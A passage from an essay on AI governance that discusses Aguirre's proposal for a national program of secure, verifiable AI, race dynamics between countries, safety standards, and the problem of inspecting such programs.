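Aguirre hopes for a change of mind like the one he sees near the end of the Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders realized that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker. They then agreed to large arms reductions. The comparison is encouraging, but those leaders had decades of evidence about what nuclear weapons do, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. More evidence of danger may come from an accident.

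### A national program for secure AI

Aguirre wants a national program for secure, verifiable AI instead of an AGI Manhattan Project. Security agencies would use their expertise to make AI tools trustworthy, so that the tools would strengthen a country's defenses as well as its power.

Such a program could develop chips with tamper-resistant controls, which the compute caps require anyway, and better protection for model weights. It could also use AI's new ability to write proofs to replace vulnerable software in hospitals and power grids with formally verified code. A country would benefit from this work even if its rivals refused every agreement.

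Stronger defenses could also make a race less attractive by reducing the damage a rival's AGI could do. Losing would then be less frightening, and the thresholds for pausing in the Roussel model would fall. Tegmark expects countries to adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft. He thinks the United States and China would then have reasons to harmonize their standards and pressure other countries to adopt them.

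But AI that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. A rival might also suspect that a large, secret security program was a cover for building AGI. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to stand out from most civilian AI because of its enormous data centers, but commercial data centers are now enormous too. Inspectors would therefore need enough access to confirm that the program wasn't training AGI, and the program would need to keep newly found flaws secret until they were fixed.
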